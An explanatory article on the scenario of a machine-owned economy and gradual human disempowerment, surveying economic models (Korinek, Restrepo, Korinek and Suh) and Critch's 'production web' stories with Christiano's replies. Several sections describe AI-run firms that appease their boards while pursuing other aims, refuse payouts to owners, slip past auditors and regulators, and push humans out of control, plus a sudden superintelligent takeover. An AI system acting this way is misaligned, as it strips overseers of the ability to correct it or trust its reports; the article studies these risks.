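# An economy in which machines own most wealth and people lose control of their future

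## What is the scenario, and what has to happen for it to come about?

A machine-owned economy is a possible future in which AI systems, or companies that no person owns or runs, hold most of the world's wealth and use it to make more. People are still alive and may live well, but they no longer have collective control, which is the ability to make the major decisions about their society together and to reverse them later. Economists, philosophers and writers on AI risk developed parts of this idea over some twenty years, though none of them proposed all of it. They disagree about whether it could happen and how bad it would be.

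In such a world, a fifty-year-old woman in a mid-sized town might not have had a job since her thirties, because a machine can do anything she could do for an employer and costs less to run than she spends on food. She lives on dividends from a few shares her parents left her and a monthly payment from the government, which taxes the automated companies. Groceries, medicine and travel are cheap, and her flat is better than the one she grew up in. She chooses her friends, her religion and what to do with her day, and she votes. But when a firm that no person runs buys the farmland north of the town for solar panels, there is nobody at the firm to persuade. The town council does not dare refuse, because the same group of firms runs the waterworks and the hospital and pays most of the tax that funds her monthly payment. The national government is in the same position on a larger scale. If it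 passed a law to shut the firms down, it could not feed people the week after.

Her income is based on *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights, all income goes to the owners of capital, and people who own none depend on charity or redistribution. The cheap goods and the impossible shutdown come from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In one of its stories, governments find that they cannot close the automated companies without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch's stories continue to human extinction, but the woman's stops well before that. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours,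 officials no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully, and when company boards overrule their AI's advice, the share price plummets.

### Title, control and benefit

Saying that machines "own" most wealth combines three questions about an asset: who owns it in law (title), who decides how to use it (control), and whose ends its returns serve (benefit). A person with a bicycle has all three, but much of the wealth in a modern economy has them split among different parties, as it did long before anyone built an AI.

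| | Title | Control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | The fund holds shares in companies; savers hold units in the fund | The fund's managers vote the shares; each company's executives run the business | The savers |
| Charity | The charity itself, or its trustees | The trustees | The charity's stated cause; nobody may pocket a surplus |
| Company with an AI chief executive | The company owns its assets; shareholders own the company | The AI from day to day, under a human board that can dismiss it | The shareholders |
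| AI-run entity without owners | The entity, if the law lets it own anything | The AI | Whatever goal the AI pursues, including the entity's own growth |

Of these four, only the AI-run entity without owners has machine-held wealth, meaning assets whose returns go to an AI system, or to an entity that an AI system runs, with no person entitled to what remains. The charity already has no owners, so if an AI that nobody could dismiss replaced the trustees, its endowment would become machine-held wealth, even if the AI kept funding the same soup kitchens. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a similar case, in which a rich philanthropist sets up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. Alexander was fairly relaxed about it because he thought such an entity would have only as much influence as it had money.

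A company with an AI chief executive could hand every decision over to AI, and its wealth would still belong to people. Whether they could do anything with that wealth besides collect dividends is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about this scenario comes from confusing ownership with control.

An ownerless entity has no residual claimant. This is the economists' term for whoever is entitled to the income left after a firm pays what it owes to workers, suppliers, lenders, the tax office and others. Suppose a firm takes in 100, pays 60 in wages and owes 30 to everyone else. Its shareholders are the residual claimants and get the remaining 10. If machines that cost 20 to run replace the workers, the shareholders get 50, at least until competitors do the same and prices fall. In an ownerless entity, the 50 goes back into the business.

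The related number for a whole economy is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital and land. The usual American figure covers businesses outside farming, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as labour compensation divided by the value of output. It fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr that EconoTimes reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Barr says the decline began in 2001.

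These figures come too early to be the first stage of the scenario. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the record came before the AI boom had properly begun. A low labour share is also compatible with any pattern of ownership. Most of what does not go to workers goes to owners of capital, and at present those owners are people, directly or through funds, companies and states. If the labour share fell to zero, everyone would have to live on property or transfers, so it would matter a great deal who owned the capital.

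### Falling behind and going under

Relative disempowerment means that people keep or improve their living standards but lose their share of influence over the economy and the state. For example, if people own all of the world's wealth at first, and their wealth then doubles from 100 to 200 while the total grows from 100 to 2,000, they are twice as rich but own only a tenth of everything. The woman in the town is in roughly this position. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms, however rich the economy is.

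Bostrom similarly distinguished two senses of being "outcompeted" in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002). A group is outcompeted in the relative sense when its share of total resources keeps shrinking, and in the absolute sense when its possessions themselves shrink until the group dies out. According to Bostrom, which of these happens depends on how well property rights are enforced. If enforcement is nearly perfect, those who spend some of their resources on unproductive things they enjoy only fall behind. Otherwise, more efficient competitors eventually replace them completely.

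Enforcement may not be enough, however. The economist Anton Korinek argues in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) that the danger to humanity comes from the scarcity of things that people and machines both need and nobody can make more of, such as land and energy. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a business-school article on Korinek's work, describes superintelligent entities commanding a growing share of scarce resources and pushing ordinary people below subsistence. It seems to follow that a person could keep every legal right and still go hungry if machines bid up the price of farmland far enough. So relative disempowerment can become absolute without any theft or breach of contract.

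The usual explanation for why machines would bid for the land is profit, but profit has a different role in this scenario. At present, nearly everyone who handles profit uses it as a means to something else. Alexander describes a battery company whose inventor hopes to improve the human race, whose workers have families to support, whose chief executive wants a yacht and whose shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries end up in an electric car that a mother buys to take her child to soccer practice. In the scenario, machines that do the same jobs more profitably replace the staff and the chief executive, an automated investment fund replaces the shareholders, and trucks that haul raw materials between factories replace the mother. The company then makes a profit in order to invest it and make more.

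An economy of such companies is profit-centred, meaning that profit is the goal that steers investment and no longer a means to what people want. This can happen without any change to the investment rule, which is to put money where the return is highest. That rule serves people tolerably well while they hold most of the purchasing power, because a profitable product is then roughly one that they want. Once machines hold most of the purchasing power, the same rule favours whatever machines buy. "Profit" is something of a simplification, since the companies in Critch's stories aim loosely at maximum production, and their real objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters left over from training.

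### Oligarchy and sudden takeover

A few people might instead own all the machines. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once robots and computers can do all the work, the share of income going to their owners will rise to 100%. Without a steep global tax on capital, nearly everything would end up with the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically with those who save and invest most. For the quarter or so of Americans who have no wealth to start from, life under such an oligarchy might feel much like life in a machine-owned economy. But production would still serve the wants of the human oligarchs, and other people could in principle tax, shame or overthrow them. In Trammell and Patel's picture, even the entrepreneurs are capital that families own and pass down. Their forecast therefore assumes that the owners keep control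 of the machines, which Beren (2024) doubts in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. The aristocrats of the industrial revolution controlled the political system at a time when factories and railways needed huge investments, and they still failed to keep their relative power. They lost it to other people, however, so the precedent supports the claim that owners can lose power but not that they can lose it to machines.

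The other neighbouring future is a sudden seizure of power by AI. Bostrom's 2002 list of risks includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. That would be a single event with an identifiable culprit, whereas a machine-owned economy could arrive through purchases, contracts and promotions, most of them legal and many of them popular. 80,000 Hours stresses that the AI systems need not deceive anyone or seek power. They follow instructions, the first firms and politicians to use them do well, and rivals copy them. This step-by-step loss of human influence, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, is called gradual disempowerment. The distinction matters in practice because a test for scheming AI would not flag a purchasing system that does exactly what its owner asked. The two futures may merge late in the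 process. Korinek lists brute force and the extraction of rents through superior intelligence, alongside ordinary saving, as ways for machines to gain resources, and machines that already held most of the wealth would be well placed to take the rest.

### The chain of claims

For the scenario to come about in full, six claims have to be true.

1. **An economy can run without people.** Production and investment would have to continue with no human workers and hardly any human customers.
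2. **Firms hand over their decisions.** Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. Handing over tasks is still some way from handing over the firm.
3. **Machines acquire assets.** Either the law treats an AI-run entity without owners as a juristic person, able to own, contract, sue and be sued, or machines hold resources in some way that the law cannot reach.
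4. **The machine share grows.** Machine-held wealth has to outgrow human-held wealth for a long time, perhaps because machines are more productive or, as Korinek suggests, more patient.
5. **People lose political power.** Voters, who still outnumber the owners of anything, would have to lose the ability to tax, regulate or break up what the machines hold.
6. **The loss cannot be undone.** If it can, the episode is a bad few decades that a later generation repairs.

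A sceptic will probably question the third claim first. Alexander reasoned that people have to invest in the first corporation, so however many corporations then own one another, the ultimate owners should be human, barring accidents, but asked readers whether this was right. Yet the third and fourth claims are also the ones that a pessimist can most easily do without. 80,000 Hours describes a route from the second claim straight to the fifth in which AI owns nothing. If overruling its software would do a company too much harm, the board has lost control, whoever holds the shares. Conversely, machines might come to hold most wealth while states kept the power to tax and dissolve the entities that held it, in which case the economy would be odd but democracy would still work.

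Several writers contributed parts of the scenario, in roughly this order. In 2002, Bostrom described a future in which the most productive types crowd out those who spend resources on what they enjoy, and in 2014 he worked through what happens to wages and capital when machines replace workers. In 2016, Alexander wrote about the "ascended economy", in which automated companies trade with one another and serve nobody. In 2018, Korinek modelled people and machines in the same way, as entities that produce and absorb resources, and concluded that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". In 2021, Critch added the production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside it. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors extended the argument from the economy to the state and culture, and called the result gradual disempowerment.

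## Could an economy run with no human workers or customers?

The most common objection is that a machine-owned economy would have nobody to sell to. Factories make cars because people want cars, so if everyone lost their jobs, the economy would lose its customers and stop. A reader named Graeme argued in the first comment under *Ascended Economy?* that owners can replace managers and investors with software, but not seven billion consumers.

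A factory depends on its customers' money rather than their wants, and the income to buy its products does not disappear when machines replace workers. When the firm in the earlier example replaces its workers, the 60 it used to pay them goes to its machine suppliers, its owners or, through lower prices, its customers. Whoever gets the money can spend it on more machines. They might hoard it and cause a slump, but people can do that with wages too.

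Some spending already goes to machines. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, sorted American spending in 2018 by whether people or machines absorbed it. Household consumption took $13.9 trillion, or 68% of GDP. Investment, which Korinek counts as spending on machines, took $3.6 trillion, or 18%, and government spending served both people and machines. The split is rough, since investment includes new houses, while much of what firms spend on running their equipment counts as a business cost and is left out of the total. Nearly all of this investment still eventually serves human buyers, but it is fair to ask whether it has to.

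### The steel loop

In Alexander's scenario, an automated battery company ends up in an economy where such companies sell only to one another. Alexander reduced this economy to two firms, one that buys steel to make mining robots and one that buys mining robots to make steel. Each accepts money or the other's product as payment, so they can keep trading even if no one else wants steel or mining robots.

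Suppose a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and digs up enough ore for 15 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then supplies the steel for one and a half new ones, so the number of robots grows by half with each generation until ore, energy or space runs short. If each robot dug up enough ore for only 8 tonnes, the number would shrink to zero. Neither outcome depends on human demand for steel. A real economy has far more products, and Alexander did not know whether a whole economy could sustain itself without people in the same way.

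Alexander then gave reasons to doubt it. People existed before companies, so the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on. A rich person could finance a closed loop but would have no reason to. If people also remain the shareholders of last resort, a loop could form only by accident. Automated systems do have accidents, as when two bidding algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest consumer, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the layer below, the mine may end up serving no purpose that anyone wants.

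This argument explains how companies start better than it explains what they do afterwards. A steel firm founded to supply carmakers will sell to a robot company instead if it pays more. Human shareholders may not change this, because those who reinvest every dividend are paying for more machines, whatever they hope to buy one day. Still, Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

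### Korinek's model of people and machines

The model in *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) does not depend on an accident, because it drops the distinction between consumers and equipment. In ordinary economics, people are agents who consume and work, while machines are objects that firms invest in. Korinek treats both as entities that absorb some of the economy's output and supply labour in return. He argues that machines absorbing electricity serves the same economic function as people consuming bread. Machines do not have to be conscious or want anything to absorb resources, as a computer virus shows.

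The model has three parts:

1. **Production.** Output is Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T). L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.
2. **Division.** People absorb X_h and machines absorb X_m, and between them they use up everything: X_h + X_m = Y.
3. **Growth.** Each population grows or shrinks according to what each member absorbs. At subsistence it holds steady, above that it can grow, and below that it declines.

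For a given T, some combinations of human and machine populations can last and others cannot. Korinek calls the boundary between them a frontier, and in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) works out its shape for a simple economy in which machines can do everything people do.

For example, suppose output is ten times the square root of the total amount of labour, and each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output a year. With no machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units and consume them all. The land is then so crowded that one more worker would add only about half a unit.

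A machine that works exactly as well as a person produces half a unit and absorbs a whole one, so adding it leaves less for people. A machine five times as productive adds 2.5 units and absorbs 1, leaving 1.5 units that can feed more people. With 94 of these machines, the land can support at most about 156 people. Beyond that point, every extra machine leaves room for fewer people. At the far end of the frontier, 500 machines produce 500 units a year and absorb all of them, and there are no people.

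That last economy is also the largest of the three. It has buyers for everything it makes, so Korinek calls the idea that humans are needed to provide demand a fallacy. The model shows that a machine-only economy involves no economic contradiction, but it doesn't show that engineers could build one, because it assumes that machines can do every job, including building and repairing one another.

The outcome depends heavily on who owns the land. When there are only people, each gets half a unit in wages and half a unit in rent from a share of the land. With 156 people and 94 machines, the wage falls to 0.2 units, a fifth of what a person needs, and the other 0.8 comes from rent. The machines earn just enough to maintain themselves. Korinek says they can be seen as property, or as "emancipated but broke". So even in the best case for people, they could not live on their wages alone. If the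 machines came to own the land, people would have only the wage and would die out.

Korinek also considers what happens if machine productivity keeps growing. In this model, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, so that machines never get more than their upkeep; machines have no use for the things needed to produce human goods; or human labour is essential to something machines cannot do without. The population could fall without famine, for example if homes became so expensive that most couples had one child or none.

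### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it can produce by giving up the least of other things.

Suppose a machine can do 60 tax returns or 60 haircuts in an hour, and a person can do one tax return or three haircuts. For each haircut, the machine gives up a whole tax return and the person gives up only a third of one. So it makes sense for the person to cut hair and the machine to do tax returns, and both gain if a haircut trades for, say, half a tax return.

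But if a person needs an hour to give three haircuts and a machine needs three minutes, nobody will pay the person more for that hour than three minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour. If food and rent cost $20 a day, the person would need to work forty hours a day to cover them. The principle still holds, but the person can't earn enough to survive.

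But if an hour of machine time costs $2,000, the same person can earn up to $100 an hour. Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses this to argue that human work can last. In his example, some computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor wastes $1,000, so the human gets the job despite producing a fifth as much. According to Smith, this can continue however good AI gets, because a richer society will always find more valuable uses for its computing power.

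The disagreement is mostly about whether machine time will stay expensive. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives reasons to think it will not. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it lasted five years, the hardware would cost about 70 cents an hour. With profits like that, firms would keep buying robots until competition pushed the price of robot work down towards its cost, and wages for the same work would fall too.

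Smith accepts that the argument needs a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. He thinks computing power may be such a limit, because chip factories keep getting more expensive to build. Energy does not meet that condition because people need it too, and if AI can turn ever more energy into profit, its owners may outbid everyone else for it. Horses lost out to motor vehicles in roughly this way. Pulling things was still what they did best, but city land and their keepers' time had become worth more in other uses. When Smith reposted the piece in 2026, two years after it first appeared, he added that the real danger was AI using up the land and energy, and that the piece could be read as a case for some limit on data centres.

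### Renting and owning a plot of land

Suppose a woman rents a plot and grows vegetables worth 10 a year after all costs except rent. She could pay at most 10 in rent, which would leave her nothing to live on. A company that wants the plot for a data centre serving other automated companies can afford 12, so the landlord rents to the company. She loses her living even though nobody has cheated or threatened her. If other farms lose their land in the same way, vegetables will also get more expensive just as she has to start buying them.

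If she owns the plot, the same offer makes her better off. She can lease it to the company for 12, spend 10 on the vegetables she used to grow, and keep 2. If the vegetables later cost more than 12, she can end the lease and grow her own again. Higher bids from the machines therefore hurt tenants but help owners.

This works only while she keeps the plot. At an interest rate of 5%, a plot that earns 12 a year sells for about 240. If she sells it and spends the money, she is a tenant again, offering 10 while companies may now offer 20. One of Korinek's policy proposals would therefore restrict what people may do with such property.

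Economists call this pressure Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until its resources barely keep it alive. According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz described two ways it could return. In one, superintelligent machines become independent of people and compete with them for scarce resources. In the other, the richest people enhance themselves with technology until they are effectively a separate species, and they outbid everyone else for resources. The second doesn't require machines to own anything, so it is closer to the oligarchy that Trammell and Patel expect.

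Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the argument with a textbook production function, in which output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work.) If land's share of income is 10%, wages fall by about 7% each time labour and capital double, because every worker has less land to work with. Ten doublings would halve wages. Epoch AI thinks better technology might make up for this for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

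Before the industrial revolution, wages stopped falling at human subsistence, because workers who could not feed themselves died and labour became scarcer. If machines can do all the work, wages can keep falling until they reach a machine's running costs, which may be much lower than a person's. One Epoch AI analyst guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These estimates are about wages rather than welfare, since people with dividends or a state pension could still live well.

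### Why wages might rise before they collapse

The land argument is about the level wages eventually reach. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how wages get there and found that workers could do well for years beforehand.

One economic model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As computing improves, machines can take over harder tasks. A shortage of any one task holds back the rest. At first automation helps workers, because machines do the easy tasks cheaply, which raises output and makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, the remaining ones can no longer employ everyone. Some people then have to do work that a machine could do just as well, and competition lowers all workers' pay to the cost of using a machine instead.

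The model starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and with machines able to do about 61% of tasks. If capital stayed at that level, the turning point for wages would come when machines could do about 82% of tasks. Building more capital delays the turning point, because labour becomes scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment, which Korinek and Suh simulated under four assumptions about how quickly machines learn the remaining tasks.

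| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
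| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI case, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, while the wage falls from about 1.4 units at the start to 0.5. So neither fast growth nor rising wages in the early years is evidence that workers are doing well.

The path of wages depends crucially on whether some tasks always remain too hard for machines. If enough do, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the difficulty of what a human brain can do, machines eventually reach it, and no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Wages also do worse if production depends on a factor in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh added one with a 10% share of income to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25, even though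 some tasks still needed people. In another version, automated research raised productivity so quickly that wages took off again, but that version left out the fixed factor.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but not about labour's share of income. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. If AGI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People can still work, but their pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

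This cap stays fixed while the economy grows, so the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that computers could one day perform 10^54 in total. Eight billion brains come to roughly 10^28, so human work would be about one part in 10^26 of the economy. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing power also settles at a constant, and wages settle with it, which undercuts Smith's claim that this value keeps rising without limit.

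Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive market they would not accept less in total. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two models start from different places. Restrepo's "before" is an economy with no computing power, which is the only kind of capital in the model. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with plenty of machines, which make their labour scarce and valuable, and the 0.5 they end up with is what they would have earned with no machines. People who moved to a real AGI-free zone would need buildings and tools, and would have to outbid AGI firms for them.

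They would need land too, and Restrepo says the proof fails if the economy depends on another scarce resource. He thinks the harm would be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and land rents together would still rise. The second reason assumes that the people who lose wages also collect the rents, which is true of workers who own their land but not of tenants.

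*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that at least one essential physical task can never be automated. If physical work as a whole gets a fixed share of income, say 20%, workers keep that 20% no matter how much cognitive work machines do, and their wages rise with output. This result holds only if machines can't do the task at any cost, and if the production function keeps physical work's share fixed even when cognitive work becomes far more plentiful than physical work.

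*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) concludes that profit would disappear. It takes the strict view that only human labour creates new value, while machines just pass on the value that went into making them. On this view, as human labour approaches zero, so do surplus value and the rate of profit, and a machine economy could not be profit-centred for long. The conclusion depends on this definition of value, however. The mining robot still turns 10 tonnes of steel into 15, and the loop can use the extra 5 to grow, whether or not they count as new value.

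### Who would pay for human work?

The best reason to expect human work to last may be that people sometimes want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds entertainment, professional sport and companionship, but points out that we also keep horses for fun, and there are far fewer horses now than before the car.

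The preference for humans may also weaken. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify having humans judge defendants. Restrepo asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if they could have a team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly and never got tired. He accepts that such a team might cost too much to be practical, and then the human therapist would keep the job, but with capped pay. Some of the preference will probably last, since people still watch human chess grandmasters long after computers overtook them.

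Even a strong preference for human workers supports jobs only if the people who hold it have money to spend. Suppose a hundred people own nothing and make their living by singing, coaching and cutting hair for one another. Every time one of them buys bread or electricity from an automated company, money leaves the group, and it only comes back if someone outside buys something from them. Automated companies might have no use for their services, but a rich human shareholder might pay a lot for them, and a government could tax the companies and use the money to hire the group. Human work could then support a great many people, but only as long as other people had enough wealth to pay for it or enough political power to fund it through taxes.

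## Why would firms hand their decisions to machines, and can machines run a firm yet?

A machine-owned economy needs firms that machines run, and people still run nearly all firms. Competition is the main reason to expect this to change. Suppose a builder's managers take two days to approve a price, while a rival's software offers one about as good in a minute. Clients in a hurry will go to the rival. The builder's owners may like their managers and trust them more than any software, but they will have to replace them or lose business.

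In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch follows this pressure through a whole economy.

### The production web

Critch's story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival tech companies turn it into a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff, and even settle quarrels, without their involvement. As the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces the chief executive in some firms, those that hold back fall behind.

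The most automated firms then start to prefer trading with one another, because they negotiate faster, handle more deals at once and come up with more inventive terms. An automated developer that wants a price within a minute has no reason to ask a builder who needs two days. These firms form a small economy in materials, property, construction and utilities. It also comes to include manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity.

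Together, these industries supply most of what a factory needs, but not the software. Then one of the firms develops an assistant for engineers that can also upgrade the management assistant. The network now needs nothing from outside, which makes it a production web. Within a few years, most of its firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Regulators cannot keep up. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their payments. Competition law doesn't help much either. American antitrust cases depend on whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for example by raising prices (the consumer welfare standard), and the production web sells to people very cheaply.

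The companies still have human boards, but the directors can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A company that serves its owners pays dividends and sends reassuring reports, but so does a company that has other aims and still needs its owners' consent. The difference appears only when the company no longer needs that consent. In Critch's story, it is then too late to act, and humanity eventually dies out.

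### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the payments, and the production web uses those banks. Governments also do better in that version, at least for a while. They make the firms report regularly on what they spend, why, and how society benefits. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or lose importance.

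In all the variants, somebody gains by automating any job that a person or an institution does more slowly than a machine could. Competition produces the outcome, and it matters little who automates each job or in what order. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from interference, and agent-agnostic because anyone can fill the roles in it. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and the group arrives no matter who is in front.

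If this is right, shutting down or fixing a single company achieves little, because another will take its place. Critch would work on the competition as well as the individual AI systems, for example by helping companies cooperate to slow down. This may even be easier than changing one company's behaviour, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to dissuade one hungry member.

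The three variants are not independent evidence, however, because Critch wrote them all. Their shared ending shows only that the outcome survives the changes Critch chose to make. No variant has the large countries agree on common rules and keep to them, and no firm finds a way to stay under human supervision while working nearly as fast as its rivals.

### Companies before AI

Some critics of capitalism think companies were already pursuing one goal too narrowly before anyone automated them. In *Feeding the Beast*, Leggett even suggests that the corporate market is itself a superintelligence whose only goal is a return on capital.

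Leggett's argument has three parts. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so most of them care only about the return. Company law requires managers to put shareholder value first, so anyone who argues for something else, from the shop floor to the chief executive, risks their job. The companies that most ruthlessly sacrifice everything else for the return attract the most capital and grow. States are supposed to protect people's welfare, but Leggett thinks companies can buy regulation that lets them avoid paying for the harm they do.

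The claim about the law is too strong, since directors usually have wide freedom to consider other interests. Companies also consist of people, who live in the towns their factories pollute and can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, so today's companies are not very good at maximising anything. But the management assistant replaces those people, so Leggett's argument may fit the production web better than it fits today's companies.

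Leggett's argument also shows that share value can differ from what shareholders want. A pensioner may own shares, through a fund, in the chemical plant that pollutes her river. A higher share price makes her richer, but she might prefer a clean river. The money still reaches her, whereas in Critch's story it eventually stops reaching anyone, and it isn't obvious why.

### Where would the money go?

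The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in the comments under Critch's post. Suppose a firm is aligned with its shareholders, meaning its AI systems try to give them what they want. Such a firm would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce about as efficiently as possible. Christiano asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

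For example, two automated steelmakers might each earn 100 a year after costs and reinvest all of it. The first does so because its software pursues growth for its own sake, and the second because its shareholders would rather be richer later. Their output, prices and speed are the same. They differ only when the shareholders ask for a dividend, which the second firm pays because its software is aligned with its owners, and the first refuses to pay. Competition explains why both firms invest so much, but it doesn't explain the refusal. Christiano concluded that the firms in Critch's story must contain misaligned AI systems, and that the remedy is to align each system with its owner.

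Christiano made the same point about the later stages of the story. He argued that an aligned chief executive would explain to the worried board what was going on. If food or clean water ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them for people as they did to secure electricity for factories.

Critch replied that the boards would give up control themselves. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop holding them. It warns that its decisions will then suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would be happier if all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. The boards would need an agreement to keep meeting, and antitrust law may hinder one.

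Critch also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. Even if a system is 99.99% faithful to what people want, its small departures could add up to a total loss over a million decisions, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This assumes that the errors compound and nobody corrects them. If the owners could put the company back on course once a year, it would never drift very far.

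Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps the board content while moving further from what the board wants. Agreeing to fewer meetings with someone doesn't excuse them for taking your things and refusing to return them when you ask. To this extent, Critch and Christiano are describing the same company and disagreeing about what to call its fault. Their more substantial disagreement is about how quickly firms that only accumulate would beat the rest.

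### The price of having other ends

Critch's central claim is that entities that use their resources only to get more tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that they would gain ground, but very slowly. Suppose the average saver puts aside 99% of their income and one owner puts aside only 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the owner is thousands of times richer than before and has had only a mild loss of relative power. Taxes usually move far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

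The result changes if pursuing other ends slows a firm down and doesn't just use a little of its money. If two firms start at equal size, and one waits for its board and grows by 10% a year while the other doesn't wait and grows by 20%, the first will have only about 15% of their combined wealth after 20 years. Critch's argument needs a gap of roughly this kind, but Critch didn't estimate its size. The gap will be small if a few people can check a company's decisions in a couple of days a year, but few companies will check them if that takes as much work as building the AI did.

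Critch used an example of two rival cultures to try to show where the advantage would come from. A group in one culture starts to value efficient business above everything else, so gradually that neither culture's leaders see a reason to meet about it. The group's automated companies make its culture more productive, and the rival culture copies them to keep up. Eventually, the efficiency-minded groups in both cultures work together so well that they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

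Christiano did not see why that group would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He also did not see why the groups would help each other. If an American manufacturer gave its methods to a Chinese competitor for free, it would lose money, and competition would favour manufacturers that charged for theirs.

The researcher Carl Shulman added that governments would intervene. A few powers have much of the world's economy and even more of its AI industry, and they already regulate companies over matters much less serious than their citizens' survival. Honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time, and a group that small could reach an agreement. Shulman accepted that this could change if AI let small countries or firms match the great powers. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance this century of a fatal race between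 cultures to give up control of their technology.

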